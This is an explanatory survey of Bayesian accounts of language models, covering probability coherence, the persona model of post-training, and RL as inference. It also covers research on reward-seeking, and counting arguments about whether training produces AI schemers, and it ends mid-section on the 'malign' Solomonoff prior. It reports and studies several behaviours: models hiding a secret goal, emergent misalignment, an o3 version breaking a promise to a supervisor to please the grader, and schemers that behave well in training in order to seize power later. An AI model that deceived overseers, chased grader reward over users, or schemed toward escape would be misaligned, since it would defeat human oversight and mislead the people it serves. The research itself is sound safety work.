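Users usually learn what a model believes by asking it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's review score passing various thresholds, and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. They also had models play Twenty Questions and identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments. Each protein task used newly invented terms and probabilities, so models couldn't rely on their training data.

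Models that answered without reasoning first generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the simpler posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. This makes them useful for science, but a model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule is using the rule as a statistical tool, and the model's opinions on other subjects needn't come from the same calculation.

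Potash (2026) tested in *Latent Coherence* whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability, which the Scientist AI proposal would train its predictor to follow. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to a report being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the report should then be $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A direct answer of 0.80 in this example would give a gap of 0.34.

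| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap estimates what remains after averaging out the effect of wording, based on a subset of questions that Potash asked in three ways. It gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from changes in wording, while Gemini's persists across wordings. More reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

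The models had almost no trouble with synthetic problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest for claims that depended on several linked facts and sources described only in words, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

The last column is the distance between the direct answer and the true probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this distance is four times the average gap, so even very coherent answers can be far from the truth. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a word like "usually" doesn't correspond to an exact number. Coherent answers can also be uninformative. In the example of the news source, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would have no gap, because $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, but its answers would contain no information about the source. Large gaps are still a useful warning. In every model they came with larger errors, partly because two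 contradictory answers can't both be right.

Reasoning can also make a model more attached to its first opinion. A Bayesian can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move them, because if they expected to become more confident, they would be more confident already. This is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) tests for violations of it by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. The paper reports entrenchment in several settings, with GPT-4o and forecasting questions among the worst, and models with worse scores were also less accurate. Training can reduce some of these failures. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to be more self-consistent and found that they violated the martingale property less often.

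### Calibration after post-training

The argument from the coins applies to pretraining, which minimises log loss. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, mostly rewards responses that people or automatic graders prefer, so there is no similar reason to expect calibrated probabilities from it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

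*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text about a user who is about to flip a coin. The assistant will calculate a dice probability if the coin lands heads and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. When asked to continue the user's text, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model usually gave each side about 50%, so post-training had introduced the bias in this setting. A similar bias could distort a model's estimates of how likely its own actions are to cause harm.

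### Inferring a character

To predict text well, a model has to infer the text's hidden causes, and one of these is its author. A model can better continue a speech, a forum argument or a scene from a novel if it can work out who is speaking and what they want. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

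In one example, researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin an answer with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The model seems to have inferred what sort of secret an AI in such a text would have, so its answer is poor evidence that it already had that goal.

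The same idea may explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for have then talked about harming people or taking over the world. In the persona account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a given insecure file. After three such files the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour.

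Now suppose the user's prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. A well-meaning programmer would write it too, so the files aren't evidence about character and the odds don't change. Researchers who added such requests to the training prompts found that the models no longer became broadly misaligned. They call this inoculation prompting, and it is the account's most useful practical result so far. Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to confidential instructions. They would rather train a model to answer "I can't say" than "I don't know", because the second answer is evidence that the Assistant lies.

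A simpler explanation is that SGD can more easily make a network more harmful in general than teach it a narrow habit. Inoculation prompting doesn't clearly rule this out, because a request in the prompt also gives the network an easy narrow rule to learn. Two other results fit the persona account better. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s, though old bird names aren't harmful. And a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German replied in German when told to be Pangolin, though its training included no examples of Pangolin's German replies.

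Research on GPT-4o's internal features also supports a link between misalignment and characters. Wang and colleagues found a feature that is more active in misaligned versions of the model and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Misbehaviour became more common when they strengthened the feature and rarer when they suppressed it.

This shows that fine-tuning can work through representations of character, but not that it weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires. SGD might just amplify whatever broad feature the examples share. A sharper test would vary how strongly the examples indicate a bad character and check whether behaviour changes in proportion to the log likelihood ratio, much as Imran and colleagues did for prompts. The persona account currently predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

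Marks and colleagues think the strict view, that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on new evidence, is somewhat too strong. The coin-flip result is one reason for doubt, since in a pure predictor the Assistant's preferences wouldn't affect a coin flip in the user's part of the text. They also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its personas has. If post-training rewarded keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch between personas until one held the user's attention. Someone who examined each persona separately would find no desire for engagement.

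## Reinforcement learning described as inference

Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that a widely used form of RL has the same optimum as a Bayesian update of the original model. This connects RL to predicting text, even though an answer can score well if no human author would have written it.

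### The penalty for leaving the original model

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to an answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the reward. If training maximises only the average of $r(x)$, the best $\pi$ puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward function, and it is rarely what people want, since a model that always writes the same story is of little use, however good the story is. Researchers had already seen milder versions, such as repetitive text, in translation, summarisation and code generation.

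Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat of divergence. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

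$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. The objective is also the same trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior that Jewson reviews as a justification for Bayes' rule, with $r/\beta$ as the log likelihood.

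Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the grader gives them rewards of 0 and 1. The update multiplies the odds of the second answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Factor | New probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum has an objective value of 0.25. The original model's value is 0.10, and a model that always gave the second answer would get −0.15, because the penalty would outweigh the extra reward.

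The penalty preserves variety because the update doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of answers with equal rewards. If the second answer has two wordings, with original probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the first wording remains four times as likely as the other.

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian description is that it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the likelihood can be 0 for any answer with a swear word and 1 for any other answer. Developers can then train the model towards the resulting posterior, or leave the model unchanged and discard its answers until one has no swear words. If the chatbot misbehaves, they can ask whether they chose the wrong target or failed to reach the right one.

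### Conditioning on success

The result is part of an older tradition called control as inference, which Sergey Levine reviewed in 2018. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating RL for agents whose weights the user can't change, repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof behind variational methods.

Researchers in this tradition invent an event called "success" and decide how probable each reward makes it. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, let the answer with reward 1 always succeed and the answer with reward 0 succeed with probability $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Now draw answers from the original model and keep only the successful ones. The second answer makes up

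$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.135} = 0.45$$

of those that remain, as before. Choosing an action becomes a matter of inferring which action was taken, given that things went well.

When outcomes depend on luck, conditioning on success can favor bad gambles. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or gamble on a one-in-four chance of 3, which is worth only 0.75 on average. If it initially chooses each half the time, and $\beta$ is again 0.5, conditioning on success makes it gamble 93% of the time, because most of the successes come from winning gambles. An agent trained by RL with a KL penalty on its choices would gamble 38% of the time. To get this more sensible answer from inference, one has to add a restriction that is not part of Bayes' rule: success can change the agent's choices but not the odds of the gamble.

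### Reward as evidence

A reward records what a grader favours, so it need not be evidence about the world in the way that a coin toss is evidence about the coin's bias. Suppose the question in the example is the capital of Australia, the original model outputs "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time, and a careless grader rewards "Sydney". At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model outputs "Sydney" 99.96% of the time, even though the reward gives no evidence that Sydney is the capital.

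Korbak and colleagues are fairly careful to say that the evidence comes from an *assumption* that the model is optimal for the reward. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) uses better terms. It calls policies (rules that assign a probability to each action) "pseudo-posteriors" when they have this form, and it calls the reward-based factor a "pseudo-likelihood". Developers also choose how strong the evidence is, and nothing about the world determines the right choice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

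So even if the original model were a perfectly calibrated forecaster, an exact update on reward could ruin its calibration.

Random rewards are a more direct test of the analogy. If a grader assigns rewards by coin toss, every answer has the same expected reward, so the optimal policy is the original model and training should accomplish nothing. Yet language models can improve under such training, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates why. In one experiment, the researchers used two versions of the language model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further five billion tokens of training. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

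A Bayesian would expect the difference, because different priors give different posteriors. The improvement is surprising because the rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so it has to come from the training procedure acting on abilities the model already has. The paper also reports that a later version of the model responded differently to two sets of questions made of random tokens, although neither set contained a real problem.

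### Training with little or no penalty

The formula gives the optimum, but real training may stop far from it. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a billion attempts, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. At $\beta = 0.01$, the formula multiplies the answer's odds by about $10^{43}$, making it practically certain. But a training run that samples a million answers has only a 0.1% chance of producing it even once. An ideal Bayesian updates every hypothesis, however improbable, whereas RL can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

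Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain the course of training. For example, other researchers had found that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula implies this relationship for small updates, but for such updates it holds along almost any smooth path away from the original model, because reward grows in proportion to the distance moved and the divergence grows in proportion to the square of that distance.

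For reasoning models, the penalty has become small or disappeared. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, used a coefficient of 0.001. If that penalty worked exactly as in the formula, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds by about $10^{434}$, so the prior would hardly matter at the optimum. Two months later, researchers at ByteDance dropped the penalty from their method DAPO because they reasoned that a model learning to think at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 also omitted it. The leading American companies don't publish their settings.

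Korbak and his colleagues argued that RL without a divergence penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without RL work well, so the divergence must explain the success. This argument is weaker now that reasoning models do very well without the penalty, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The original model still influences the result, though. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. To see why, suppose a simple version of RL in which each training step multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ steps, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\eta t r}$, which is the penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 0.01$,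 the second answer in the example reaches 0.45 after 200 steps and 0.9996 after 1,000. In this version, a run without a penalty passes through the optimal policies for smaller and smaller penalties, so stopping it early has the same effect as a penalty.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from a large training project that supports something close to this. It borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours change during RL. In its equation, a behaviour's change in each batch is proportional to how common it already is, multiplied by its average reward advantage. Applied to the reward itself, the equation implies that reward rises at a rate proportional to the spread of scores among a model's answers, so progress stops when all the answers score alike.

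The Beam researchers fitted the single constant in this equation on one run, then used the equation to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, and the equation did better than a forecast based only on the best score the model could reach in several attempts. They then used their predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed habits such as unnecessary formatting.

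Bayes' rule also increases a hypothesis's probability in proportion to its current probability and its advantage over the average. Natural selection has the same form, but we don't conclude from this that an evolving population has beliefs. The equation supports using a model's initial behaviour as a guide to its later behaviour, but it doesn't show that the trained model represents the world accurately.

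### Staying close to an imitator

A strong penalty may be intended as a safety measure, whether or not RL is inference. If the original model imitates people the developers trust, staying close to it should rule out anything those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this fails in unfamiliar situations when the original model is a Bayesian imitator.

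The problem comes from hypotheses that the data can't rule out. Suppose an imitator is trained on human behaviour up to 2030. One of its hypotheses is the true account of how people behave. Under another, people behave that way until 2031 and then do whatever earns the most reward. The two fit the training data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, a Solomonoff-style prior makes it about a million times less probable, and more data from before 2031 can't change that ratio.

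When 2031 comes, an agent that starts maximising reward incurs a penalty of about 14 nats, because the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to such behaviour. The agent incurs this penalty only once. After a few strange actions, the imitator assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that predicts them, and therefore to more actions of the same kind, so the total divergence stays below about 14 nats whether the agent takes a thousand such actions or a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the total penalty is 1.4 units of reward. If the developers could use the real people's probabilities, and those people had a one-in-a-million chance of taking each action, the penalty for a thousand actions would be about 14,000 nats.

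This bound makes Solomonoff induction a good predictor, but here it creates a problem for developers. The mixture loses little by keeping an odd hypothesis, so an agent incurs only a small penalty for acting on one. A real language model isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and may give such hypotheses far less or far more weight. We therefore can't infer from this argument how likely the failure is in present systems, only that better Bayesian prediction wouldn't remove it.

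Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any hypothesis whose posterior weight passes a threshold. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis about human behaviour passes the threshold, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real people would. The divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the divergence from the people themselves, so the penalty is at least as strict. They summarise the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

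The guarantee may leave the agent able to do very little on its own. If the hypotheses disagree about nearly every action in a new situation, no policy stays close to the pessimistic imitator, and the agent has to keep asking for help. The threshold also has to be low enough to admit the true hypothesis, which again must be among those the agent considers.

### Models that follow the grader

A model that gives the right answers throughout training may have learned to help the user or to produce whatever the grader rewards. If both aims lead to the same answers, they earn the same reward, and the update in Korbak's formula can't favour either. The difference starts to matter when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

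In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two motives. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate behaviour it had read about.

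Both preferences are needed because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers found this ambiguity in early tests. They also checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

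The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
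|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader shifted the late version by 78 percentage points and the early one by 16. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader over users or leadership also rose during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed relatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

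The promise result is striking, but both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The effect also varied in size between tests, and the researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested. The o3 versions are not the model OpenAI released.

The invented documents changed the model's beliefs through ordinary next-token training, and the late version then acted on those beliefs to get reward. This behavior is awkward for the view that language models are predictors. More accurate beliefs about the grader would make such a model better at getting high scores from it, so improving a model's predictions won't make it safer if RL has taught it to use them to get reward. The Scientist AI proposal bans training on outcomes partly for this reason.

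The result fits the persona account if RL selected a character who tries to please graders. That is plausible, though the account didn't predict how strong the tendency would become. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RL and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less RL than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

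### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If only some RL runs produce reward-seeking, it would help to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test explanations they had previously only argued about. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework empirically on several RL pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to hypothesize that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied.

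Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 kinds, it gets one step. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every kind of task, so this strategy gets up to 1,000 steps in both cases.

Arithmetic and careful reading also help with almost every task, so varied training should strengthen them too. The effect is worrying only where working out what the grader wants gets more reward than trying to do the task well, or is easier to learn.

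Korbak's formula leaves out this effect because it depends on each policy's total reward and its probability under the original model, not on which policies training can reach in a limited number of steps. Starting probabilities still matter in the toy model, but reward-seeking can begin with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and task variety are both on logarithmic scales. If real training behaves like this model, developers who keep adding new kinds of task can't rely on reward-seeking's initial rarity to stop it from dominating.

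## Safety arguments that treat training as a draw from a prior

A model that seeks reward behaves differently when its beliefs about the grader change, so researchers can test for reward seeking. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Scheming would be harder to detect than reward seeking because a scheming model would also try to pass any test of its motives.

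Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate from general principles how likely training is to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people and understands that it is in training. Much of the case for worrying rests on counting the models that would do well in training and asking how many are schemers.

### The counting argument

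Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Several motives would earn it full marks. It might want gold coins, or something that nearly always goes with them, such as round golden objects. It might want reward itself, as the late version of o3 seemed to. Or it might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collect coins only so that training won't change this goal before it can act freely. A model that wanted staples would behave in the same way. The argument then runs:

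1. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. Most of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. SGD is about equally likely to produce any of the high-reward models, so it will probably produce a schemer.

The premise about SGD is the Bayesian one. If all these models do equally well in training, they have the same likelihood, so training doesn't change the prior odds between them. The argument also assumes that the prior gives every model the same weight.

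Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because SGD might favour one whole class of models. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and you don't know which food a friend prefers, you can't infer much from the number of restaurants about where the friend ate. He relies more on a "hazy" version: a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version isn't very principled.

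The condition that scheming is a good strategy also matters, because training might keep changing a model's goal however well the model behaves. Good behaviour would then not protect the goal.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, bases the argument on simplicity. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. Since a schemer can have almost any goal, SGD can select one that is very short to write down, whereas a model whose goals actually match its developers' may need a longer description.

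### One honest model and a thousand schemers

Suppose the only models that get full reward are one honest model and 1,000 schemers. The probability that training produces a schemer depends on how much weight the prior gives each model.

| Prior | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every model | 99.9% |
| Equal weight for the two classes | 50% |
| Half the weight for each extra bit, with schemers 8 bits longer | 80% |
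| Half the weight for each extra bit, with schemers 15 bits longer | 3% |

The last two rows use the same rule and differ by seven bits, less than it takes to store one letter of text. Nobody can estimate the length of a schemer's algorithm nearly that precisely. An argument that dangerous predictors are rare would help the Scientist AI proposal, but any such argument also needs a measure.

Training can also overcome a large majority of schemer-like goals if schemers perform even slightly worse. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. In a Bayesian calculation, odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 correspond to about 69 nats. If schemers' loss were 0.0001 nats higher per training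 example than that of honest models, about 693,000 examples would make the odds even. But if schemers performed exactly as well, no amount of data would change the odds.

### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 examples give nonsense on other problems. Because there are 19,999 possible answers, a function chosen at random from this set would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts, yet real networks do learn to add.

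Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that demonstrates this. The researchers rewarded a classifier for failing on held-out data and obtained networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracy close to chance. Many of these networks had weights close to those that SGD normally finds, which gave 98.5% test accuracy.

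Belrose and Pope argue that the case for expecting scheming wrongly relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. The principle fails for a falling die, which can have any orientation in the air but almost never comes to rest on a corner. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

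The parody is effective against a prior that gives every function equal weight. Hubinger answers, and other commenters on the post repeat, that we should count settings of the weights instead. Suppose a network has 20 one-bit weights. A rule that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings implement it, while a rule that fixes 15 has only 32 settings. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues explain why networks generalise in the same way. This kind of counting argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

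This protects the argument from the parody, but the argument now depends on simplicity rather than on the number of goals. One commenter gave the example of a coin landing heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. Another commenter answered that any count requires a measure, and that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure. The sceptic replied that this reasoning would also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants.

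They also disagreed about an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained on video game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go to the coin, and not any of the countless strange rules that would also have fitted the new episodes. The reply is that an agent that plays a simple video game can't scheme. For a capable planner with a long-term goal, collecting the coin during training is the best policy whatever the goal is, so moving the coin doesn't rule out any of those goals. This reply is sound, but it means the argument applies only once training has produced a strategic planner with long-term goals.

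Belrose and Pope also parody the hazy version of the counting argument by arguing that a network could overfit in many ways, so overfitting deserves serious weight. Researchers once took that worry seriously and were wrong. They found out by measuring performance on test data, but a schemer would do well on its tests. The history of overfitting shows that a hazy count is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the same kind of experiment can settle the question of scheming.

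### Whether there are goals to count

Counting goals makes sense only if a model has something like a slot that holds a goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope think SGD is unlikely to build such a slot, because keeping the machinery general enough to pursue any goal wastes capacity. They see goals as a way to describe patterns of behaviour.

Even an explicit objective inside a system may not determine what the system does. In one thought experiment, a hospital planner uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searches through enormously many plans, it will probably find a bad plan that the classifier rates well, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It won't necessarily find a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator,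 because nothing in the classifier's training data would make blackmail score well. In this account, the classifier acts like a Bayesian update on the language model's prior over plans.

This is a good reason not to treat all the possible contents of a goal slot as equally likely. The safety problem remains even if we don't mention goals, because two networks that behave alike in training may behave differently when they get a chance to seize power. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write out such chains.

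### Three answers about a random chord

In May 2026 *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* revived the debate with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, then draw a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method:

- Choosing two random points on the circumference and joining them gives 1/3.
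- Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord at right angles to it gives 1/2.
- Choosing a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly distributed, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post compares describing an AI's complex mind by its "goals" to a map projection. Both shrink some regions and stretch others, as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

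A commenter objected that friendly goals occupy a tiny share of the space under nearly any measure that doesn't have a lot of specific information built into it. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces intelligent animals with legs quite easily.

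By the end, the two were closer than their opening positions suggest. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, which he saw as a departure from Belrose and Pope. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at effectively zero, but thought that pretraining on human text might raise it to around 20% and post-training to perhaps 50%. The figures were illustrative, but nearly all of the final estimate comes from the effects of training rather than the original count.

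If SGD doesn't sample from a posterior, the strict counting argument can't convert a number of models into a probability. The experiments by Mingard's team support that conversion only for common functions on easy tasks. Even if SGD sampled perfectly, the probability of getting a schemer would be unknown, because nobody has measured what share of weight space schemers occupy. Scherlis and Belrose found that a badly generalising classifier had a small volume, which is mildly encouraging, but a schemer might generalise very well.

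The observation that good behaviour in training is compatible with several motives doesn't depend on a prior, so it still holds. So does another of Carlsmith's arguments, about the path that SGD takes. Once a model understands its situation, the smallest change that gets it full reward might be one that makes it a schemer, because schemer-like goals are common enough for one to be close to the model's current state. This argument still relies on there being many schemer-like goals, but it assumes only that SGD makes small local improvements, which it does, and not that SGD samples from a prior. It is an open question whether small steps can produce a schemer this way.

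### Simplicity against speed

A simplicity prior like Solomonoff's favors shorter programs, regardless of how long they run. The speed prior, which *Learning Universal Predictors* lists among the approximations to Solomonoff induction and credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber, also gives less weight to slower programs. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight about as much as adding one bit to its length.

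Researchers care about the difference between simplicity and speed priors because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop, while an honest model can go straight to the task. One would expect a simplicity prior to favour schemers, but a speed prior to favour honest models because they need less reasoning.

Carlsmith tries to compare the speed a network loses by scheming with the simplicity it gains. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters can take 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence, and deciding to scheme uses ten of them, or 0.1% of its thinking time. Suppose also that the network has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any of them, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. He concludes that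 the lost speed probably outweighs the added simplicity.

But putting the same figures into an actual speed prior gives the opposite answer. Running for 0.1% longer is equivalent to adding only 0.0014 bits to a program's length. Shortening the goal by 50 bits multiplies the program's weight by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, so the prior strongly favors the schemer. The results conflict because Carlsmith asks how much performance a network could gain by using its resources elsewhere, while a prior weights programs by length and time whether or not those resources would be useful elsewhere. His approach seems closer to what SGD does, since SGD responds to performance and we know of no rule by which it halves a network's chances for every extra bit.

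The argument also leads to practical suggestions that don't depend on a Bayesian account of training. Carlsmith proposes putting models under time pressure, making them reason in human-readable text, and setting traps that look like chances to escape. Each would make a model lose more reward by scheming.

If "simple" just means "likely to be produced by training", then the claim that training favours simple models is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Carlsmith warns about this, as do Belrose and Pope.

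### Reasoners inside the Solomonoff prior

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign". He worried about people using an ideal predictor to make important decisions, for example by having it forecast what a camera will record.

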